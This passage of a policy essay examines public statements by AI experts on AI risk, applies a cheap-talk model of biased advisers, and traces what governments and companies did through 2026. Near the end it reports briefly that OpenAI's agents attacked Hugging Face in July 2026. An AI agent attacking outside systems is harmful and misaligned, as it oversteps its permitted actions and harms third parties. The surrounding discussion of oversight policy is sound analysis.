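Surveys suggest that the public accepts advocacy in principle. Viktoria Cologna and colleagues surveyed 71,922 people for *Trust in Scientists and Their Role in Society Across 68 Countries* (2025). Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. About 52 per cent thought scientists should be more involved in making policy, and only 23 per cent thought they should not advocate specific policies. But these questions, like general statements, don't name a policy, so respondents can agree that scientists should advocate policies while imagining ones they like.

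No comparable experiment on AI experts is well known, and the results from climate science may not carry over. Many prominent AI experts work or have worked for companies that the policies would regulate, whereas few people suspect climate scientists of having a financial stake in fossil fuels. An experimenter could adapt Kotcher's design fairly easily by inventing an AI researcher and having her either describe a danger, ask for outside audits or demand a pause. Half the readers would learn that she works at a university, and half that she works at an AI company. It would also be worth asking readers separately whether they trust her on what AI systems can do and on which policy is best.

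### Why an adviser with a stake speaks in broad terms

Distrust of company experts has a theoretical basis. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel found that when a decision maker knows an adviser's interests differ from their own, the adviser can credibly convey only coarse information.

In the standard example, the danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the adviser knows the number. The official wants a policy whose strictness equals the danger, and knows that the adviser wants one stricter by a fixed amount, the bias *b*. The adviser can make any claim about the danger without penalty, and the official can't check it.

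Suppose the adviser's bias is 0.05 and the danger is 0.30, so he would like a strictness of 0.35. If the official believed exact numbers, the adviser would report a danger of 0.35. But the official would expect this and subtract 0.05, so the adviser would add more, and exact numbers would soon mean nothing.

Now suppose he can say only "low", "medium" or "high", and the official responds to each word with the middle of the range it covers.

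| Actual danger | What the adviser says | Strictness the official chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.133 | "Low" | 0.067 |
| 0.133 to 0.467 | "Medium" | 0.300 |
| 0.467 to 1 | "High" | 0.733 |

When the danger is 0.30, he still wants a policy strictness of 0.35. Truthfully saying "medium" gets him 0.30, but exaggerating to "high" gets him 0.733, which is much too strict even for him. He therefore tells the truth, and coarse words are credible because even the smallest possible exaggeration is large.

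Each cut-off must fall where the adviser is indifferent between two messages. At a danger of 0.133 he wants 0.183, which is equally far from 0.067 and 0.300. Each range is therefore longer than the one below it by 4*b*, here 0.2. An equilibrium with *N* messages also requires 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* to be less than 1. For *b* = 1/20 the expression is 0.6 with three messages and 1.2 with four, so three is the maximum. At a bias of 1/4 or more, even two messages are impossible, so the official learns nothing and chooses 0.5 whatever the adviser says.

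A coarse statement can still be informative. In this example, the three words remove about 81 per cent of the official's uncertainty, measured by the variance of the danger. This gives some support to short statements. If readers suspect the signatories of self-interest, a phrase like "global priority" may convey nearly as much as they would believe from any statement, and a precise estimate of the risk would add little.

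The direction of the bias also matters. This adviser wants strict rules, so when he says "high" he could mean more than half of all cases, while his "low" is quite precise. If he wanted lax rules, "high" would be the precise message. So if the heads of AI companies want less regulation than the public does, their signatures on a warning about extinction are good evidence of danger. But Fortune's writer suspected that such warnings also advertise how powerful the technology is, and a company might even welcome rules that burden its rivals. Unlike the official in the model, who knows the adviser's bias, readers of the *Statement on AI Risk* have to guess which way the signatories are biased.

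Signed statements differ from the model in three other ways. The adviser knows the danger exactly, whereas AI experts disagree about it. He also chooses his own message, while most signatories get a finished text and can only sign or refuse, unless they can ask for changes as Acemoglu did. Finally, the model has one adviser, but a statement can have many signatories. When people with opposed interests sign the same text, a single bias can't explain all the names, which is a good reason to value a list that includes both Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen. A thousand signatories who share an employer and a social circle add much less credibility.

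Signing can also bring a penalty, while talk in the model carries none. An employee who publicly asks for a slowdown may annoy her manager, and a researcher who predicts disaster may look foolish in ten years. Michael Spence, one of the laureates who signed *We Must Act Now*, is famous for showing that an action with a downside for the person taking it can be credible when words are not. By that reasoning, the seven people who signed *A Right to Warn* by name carry more weight per person than the tens of thousands on the pause letter, most of whom risked nothing by signing. The other six signatories of *A Right to Warn*, all current or former OpenAI employees, stayed anonymous and so avoided much of that risk.

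The most important difference from the model is that readers can check some of what they are told, whereas the official in the model has only the adviser's word. The model fits claims about how dangerous unreleased systems are. But given a draft law, a legislator's staff can work out for themselves which companies a licence would cover and whether the regulator has enough inspectors, and the answer is the same whoever wrote the draft.

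## What governments and companies did after the statements

Organisers of expert statements hope that the signatures will persuade somebody to act, but it is hard to find out whether they do. Ministers rarely explain why they chose a measure, and experts usually ask for things that officials were already discussing.

### How to judge influence

A statement can have four kinds of results. The public may pay attention to it, officials may cite it, a government may start a new process such as a summit, and a legislature may pass a binding rule. These need not come in order, since a legislature can adopt a measure without anyone mentioning the experts who asked for it.

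Political scientists have the same difficulty measuring the influence of lobbyists. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Andreas Dür, 2008) describes three methods: tracing how officials reached a decision, asking the people involved whose views mattered, and comparing the outcome with what each group wanted. All three can mislead, because officials leave most of their reasons out of the record, participants may exaggerate their own part, and a group may get what it wanted by luck.

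To judge whether an expert statement had any effect, it helps to ask whether anybody adopted its request, whether officials named the statement when they acted, and whether they had already planned the step. Timing alone is little evidence of influence. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in the week the pause letter came out, but it acted over personal data, a recent leak and missing age checks, and would probably have done the same without the letter.

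A citation is better evidence, but officials cite experts for several reasons. Carol Weiss's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979) distinguishes officials who use research to solve a problem, those whose thinking it gradually changes, and those who use it to argue for a position they already hold. Suppose a prime minister was 70 per cent likely to call a summit, and an expert statement raised that to 80 per cent. Even if he quotes the statement in his opening speech, it added only ten percentage points to the likelihood of a summit.

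### 2023: the pause and the sentence

No leading laboratory announced a pause after the March 2023 letter. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* concluded in 2025 that the letter had made headlines but had not affected the industry's pace.

OpenAI did hold off on training GPT-5. Altman said in April 2023 that the company was not training it and would not for some time, and he told a Senate subcommittee in May that it had no plans to start within six months. But he was describing OpenAI's existing schedule, and Google was training its Gemini model at the time. Checking only whether OpenAI trained a successor to GPT-4 in that period could therefore give the false impression that the letter had worked.

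The letter had more success with officials, though they didn't take up its main request. Within days, UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency, mentioned the call for a pause and urged governments to carry out its recommendation on AI ethics, which they had adopted in 2021. UNESCO was using the letter as ammunition in Weiss's sense. In April, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act published a reply. They found some of the letter alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention. They promised rules for the large general models behind products like ChatGPT, and asked the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and President Biden to convene a world summit on AI. The letter's request was detailed, but the parliamentarians used it mainly to put AI on the agenda.

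Some of the letter's secondary requests also resemble later policy. The signatories wanted governments to track large pools of computing power, and Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report large computing clusters. The order doesn't mention the letter, and other people had proposed similar measures, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the letter influenced the order.

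Officials quoted the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* more directly. Von der Leyen read it out in her State of the Union speech on 13 September 2023, attributing it to hundreds of leading developers, academics and experts. She then called for a global framework of guardrails, governance and guiding innovation. For guardrails, she pointed to the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed two years before the statement. For governance, her main proposal was a newer idea, an international panel on AI like the one that assesses climate science.

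The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, read out the same sentence on 26 October, a week before hosting the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. He immediately added that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now", because some experts thought it would never happen. In the same speech he announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models.

The order of events makes it hard to give the statement much credit for the summit or the institute:

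| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 April | Britain announces £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models, from which the institute later grew |
| 24 May | Sunak meets Altman, Hassabis and Amodei; his office mentions "existential threats" afterwards |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety releases the statement |
| 7 June | Sunak announces the summit |
| 26 October | Sunak quotes the statement |
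| 1–2 November | Governments meet at Bletchley Park |

Sunak had heard the warning in person from three of the most prominent signatories six days before they published it. He probably learned little from the statement, but it made mentioning extinction in public easier for a prime minister, who could attribute the idea to hundreds of experts. At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not use the word "extinction".

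The signatories wanted governments and companies to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Nobody can say whether they did, because the signatories didn't describe what governments would do differently as a result.

In TIME's *AI Experts Call For Policy Action to Avoid Extreme Risks*, Bengio said that he and his co-authors wanted *Managing AI Risks*, published in October 2023, to help policymakers, the media and the public understand the risks and some of what people have to do about them. The paper asked companies, among other things, to publish if-then commitments. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the companies could adequately reduce them. That is close to what the paper had asked for, but Anthropic had published a policy of this kind a month before the paper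 came out, and the British government had asked companies for their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. The paper may have helped an idea that was already gaining support, but the Seoul promises are poor evidence that it started the idea.

### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter. The signatories argued that employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account while governments lack effective oversight, but that confidentiality agreements often keep them quiet. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help enough, because they mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

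They wanted four commitments from companies: no gagging agreements, an anonymous channel, open criticism and no retaliation. A company would not be allowed to punish criticism by withholding pay or shares that somebody had already earned. Its anonymous channel would have to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Employees could speak openly as long as they protected trade secrets, and could publish confidential information about risks only after other channels had failed.

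OpenAI had partly dealt with gagging agreements before the letter appeared. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI made departing employees promise never to criticise the company if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo, who later signed the letter, had refused to make the promise. Within days, this report about a specific contract led OpenAI to tell former employees that it would not take their shares, and to release most of them from the promise.

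OpenAI answered the letter by pointing to channels it already had, including an anonymous hotline, but did not adopt the four commitments. Anthropic moved closer to them in October 2024, when it promised in its safety policy not to impose agreements that might discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public. It also promised an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy. William Saunders, who signed the letter, testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2024.

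California went further in September 2025 with SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, which makes some protections for employees binding.

| What the signatories wanted | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism | A developer may not use a contract to stop certain employees from reporting serious dangers to the authorities or to managers who can act; criticism in public is not covered |
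| An anonymous channel to the board, regulators and independent experts | Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to whoever used it, and report to directors every quarter; there is no independent expert body |
| A culture of open criticism | Nothing |
| No retaliation against people who go public as a last resort | No protection for going to the press |

The law is narrower than the letter in other ways. It protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer without those duties who discovers a danger must rely on California's general whistleblower law. The danger must also be specific and substantial and arise from a risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. But the law lets employees sue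 over retaliation, while the signatories had asked only for promises.

An earlier bill by SB 53's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, already protected whistleblowers when the state senate passed it in May 2024, two weeks before the letter appeared. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill, SB 1047, and convened a group of experts, whose report guided SB 53. The letter probably helped mainly by giving legislators a concrete reason for a clause they already had.

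Congress has not followed California in protecting AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill to do so in May 2025. In November 2026 the podcaster Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, still listed such protection as something the next Congress might do. He saw signs that more than two-thirds of members might support it, along with mandatory incident reporting.

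### The Red Lines deadline

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gave governments until the end of 2026 to agree on red lines, so anyone can check whether they met the deadline. By early December 2026 they had not agreed, and there was no sign that they would in time.

By late July the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* had more than 300 prominent signatories, up from 200 at its launch, and over 90 organisations. The campaign reports that it had engaged with diplomats from more than twenty countries, and that a UNESCO network had set up a subgroup to identify and refine possible red lines. This process is new, but civil society groups and academics take part in it, and governments need not follow their proposals.

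The organisers had also published a series of steps they hoped governments would take, including two in the second half of 2026.

| Hoped-for step | What happened |
|---|---|
| The UN's July Dialogue on AI in Geneva produces a set of clear, verifiable lines | Representatives of 170 countries attended; the next Dialogue is in May 2027 |
| By the end of the year, the UN General Assembly invites negotiations, or a group of willing states launches them | Neither seems to have happened by early December; on 23 November the UN secretary-general asked for a framework within a year |

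Donmez (2026) reported in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* that the Dialogue attracted more than 4,000 participants and 1,500 written submissions. One of its two chairs warned governments not to "stop the innovation". Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, said countries didn't need to wait for all 193 members to agree before protecting children. The second Dialogue will open about five months after the deadline, based on the date given in dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*.

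Governments came closest to the second step on 21 September, when Finland and Norway launched a *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Leaders of countries including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore endorsed it. The countries asked companies for mandatory testing before release. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The article's list of supporters includes neither the United States nor China. There are evidently willing states, as the Red Lines organisers wanted, but they agreed to explore an institution, not to negotiate prohibitions.

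France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, but it produced its own text seven weeks later. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), policymakers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating advanced models. The efforts they list as foundations include the Seoul commitments and the Finnish and Norwegian call, but not the Red Lines call. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed and promised mechanisms for shutting their models down. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reported that CeSIA, the French safety group that helped organise the Red Lines call, complained that the text lacked enforcement power. The complaint seems fair, because the Red Lines organisers had asked for robust enforcement and the French presidency gave neither a timetable nor penalties, according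 to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

UN officials have moved towards the campaign's language. In September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). But diplomats used the phrase long before AI researchers did, and the Beijing scientists had already applied it to AI in 2024, so Türk may not have taken it from the campaign.

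At a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged UN members to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods of verifying risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported. If governments meet his deadline, they will have a framework by November 2027, nearly eleven months after the Red Lines deadline, and it may contain no prohibitions.

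Even that is doubtful under President Trump, who told a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders on 19 November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control and stifle AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). The campaign's target date was ambitious under any president, but no wording would have made Trump sign the treaty, because he rejects it in principle.

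### The ban on superintelligence

The *Statement on Superintelligence* had even less effect on legislation. As of December 2026, no national legislature seems to have enacted the ban that the signatories want. The best-known bill in Congress on superintelligence would not impose the ban, but would make developers submit their most advanced systems to a federal testing programme. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it three weeks before the statement, so it can't be a response.

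Congress would have difficulty passing a ban over a veto anyway. Wiblin expected Democrats to have at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats after the November elections. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat supported a bill, it would need about 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

The term "super intelligence" has also become less useful because the Trump administration now prefers it as the name for AI in general. A legislator who proposed to ban superintelligence would have to explain that she didn't mean the chatbots her constituents use.

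### "We Must Act Now"

The economists published their statement in July 2026, so governments have had less than five months to act on it. None seems to have adopted a measure in response.

When Trump created a Super Intelligence Force in October, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, he remarked that many people expect AI to matter more than the Industrial Revolution. The economists had written much the same in their statement, but others had made similar comparisons, including Hassabis, who didn't sign the statement and had compared advanced AI to ten industrial revolutions that April.

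The Force also has a different purpose from the one the economists had in mind. Clayton must plan for threats that AI makes possible and coordinate the government's efforts to keep America ahead. In November, Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* still asked Washington to pay as much attention to workers as to those threats. The column proposes more money for community colleges, so that they can teach more students and design courses related to AI. An official could estimate the cost of that proposal, but it would be hard to tell whether she was responding to the economists, who asked for institutions but didn't say which ones.

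### From "Pacing the Frontier" to particular steps

The employees' letter seems to have produced more results within months. It launched on 28 July with 1,134 signatures, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Schulman wrote in a comment on the letter's website that he signed because it helps establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. It had some effect of this kind, since the heads of rival companies were publicly discussing a slower pace before the end of September.

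Dario Amodei turned the general idea into particular measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September, he proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators:** Outside experts work inside the laboratories, where they can verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor new systems.
- **Coordination among companies:** The leading developers agree on how fast to advance.
- **Global cooperation:** Governments work together on the pace of development.

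Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to outside evaluation without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier AI development and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk also agreed, but only in a short post. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) reports that by October, Anthropic had let outsiders evaluate its latest model before release.

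Amodei and Altman quickly promised the one step that a company can take alone. The second step, a pact to slow down, may be illegal because it could look like an agreement between rivals to limit what they produce, which competition law exists partly to prevent. Lawyers soon noticed this problem. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, treat the essay as the start of a new phase in the debate. Only governments can grant a legal exemption for safety agreements, which would be one of the governance tools the employees asked for.

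The third step depends on governments that distrust one another. The *Observer* columnist reports that China suspects American calls for a slowdown are a coordinated effort to stop it from catching up. Amodei has given China some reason for suspicion, since he also wants to restrict the transfer of advanced chips to it. On 25 September the United States nevertheless announced that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue. These measures might help after an accident, but neither side has agreed to slow down.

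On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on AI safety. Vice President Vance said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The companies promised to monitor what their systems can do, create internal teams to do so, work with outside auditors, and set up an independent committee to oversee the teams. Trump called the accord morally binding, which means nobody can enforce it in court.

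Unlike the Paris Call, the accord now has dates. After a meeting at the White House, the companies promised to create the teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026). They want the committee that will judge whether they have kept their promises to meet by 31 January 2027. Outsiders will soon be able to check whether the companies have done these things, but it will be harder to tell how independent the committee is, because the companies it judges are setting it up.

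The employees had asked for the United States to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, and none of these steps quite does that.

| Step | What it could do | Why it falls short of the request |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Show outsiders what a laboratory is doing | Two companies act by choice, without the government |
| US–China channel and dialogue | Let the two governments share warnings | No known commitment to build tools for pacing |
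| White House accord | Make six companies monitor their own systems | Voluntary, and limited to American companies |
| Paris Call | Help a company stop its own model | Doesn't slow the field as a whole |

Embedded evaluators come closest to what the employees' letter asked for. A country or company will agree to slow down only if it can check that its rivals are slowing down too, and evaluators inside the laboratories could do some of that checking. But Trump opposes pacing AI development, so the government the employees wrote to has rejected the letter's main purpose, though it has accepted some measures that resemble parts of it.

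### What these cases show about specificity

How much the eight statements specify has no simple relation to what happened next. Heads of government quoted the *Statement on AI Risk*, which settles none of the six elements. The closest matches with later commitments and laws came after *A Right to Warn*, which settles four, and *Managing AI Risks*, which settles five, but in both cases somebody had started on the measure before the statement appeared. The pause letter also settles four, and its main request failed completely.

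The burden a request imposes seems to matter at least as much as its detail, as it did for signatures. A company can tolerate an anonymous hotline much more easily than a six-month halt in training. Timing also matters, since the 2023 statements reached governments that were planning summits and laws, while the 2026 statements reached an American president who had already rejected binding rules. With eight statements and at least three possible causes, nobody can separate the effect of wording from that of the other causes.

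The comparison is also unfair to specific statements, because readers can see when they fail. The laboratories didn't pause, and it will be clear on 1 January 2027 whether governments have agreed on red lines. Nobody can show that governments ignored a request to make something a priority or to build guardrails, so a general statement may look more successful merely because its signatories never said what would count as failure.

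The Hugging Face breach makes it harder to judge what effect the most recent statements had. OpenAI's agents attacked the company in mid-July 2026, two weeks before the employees published their letter, and ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) introduced the letter with a caption about the incident. The breach probably persuaded some people to sign, and it gave governments a separate reason to act. It could therefore explain both the letter's success and the policies that followed, even if no official read the letter.

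What governments and companies chose to do suggests whether they were responding mainly to the breach or to the letter. Those responding to the breach would want incident reports, better internal controls and ways to shut down a model, while those responding to the letter would want tools for slowing development in several countries at once. The White House accord, the incident channel with China and the Paris Call are mostly responses of the first kind. Amodei's essay and the Finnish and Norwegian proposal for an institution that could verify what developers are doing are of the second kind. On this evidence, the breach had more influence on governments, and the letter had more on the companies whose employees signed it.

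Specific proposals may still have helped governments choose. John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that proposals often circulate among specialists for years until an event makes politicians look for a solution. Bengio and his colleagues asked for mandatory incident reports in 2023. Three years later, after several incidents, the Paris Call, Guterres's requests and Wiblin's list of measures that Congress might pass all included incident reporting. Aviation regulators have collected such reports for decades, so officials could have thought of it without AI researchers. But officials who wanted incident reporting already had a proposal backed by well-known people.
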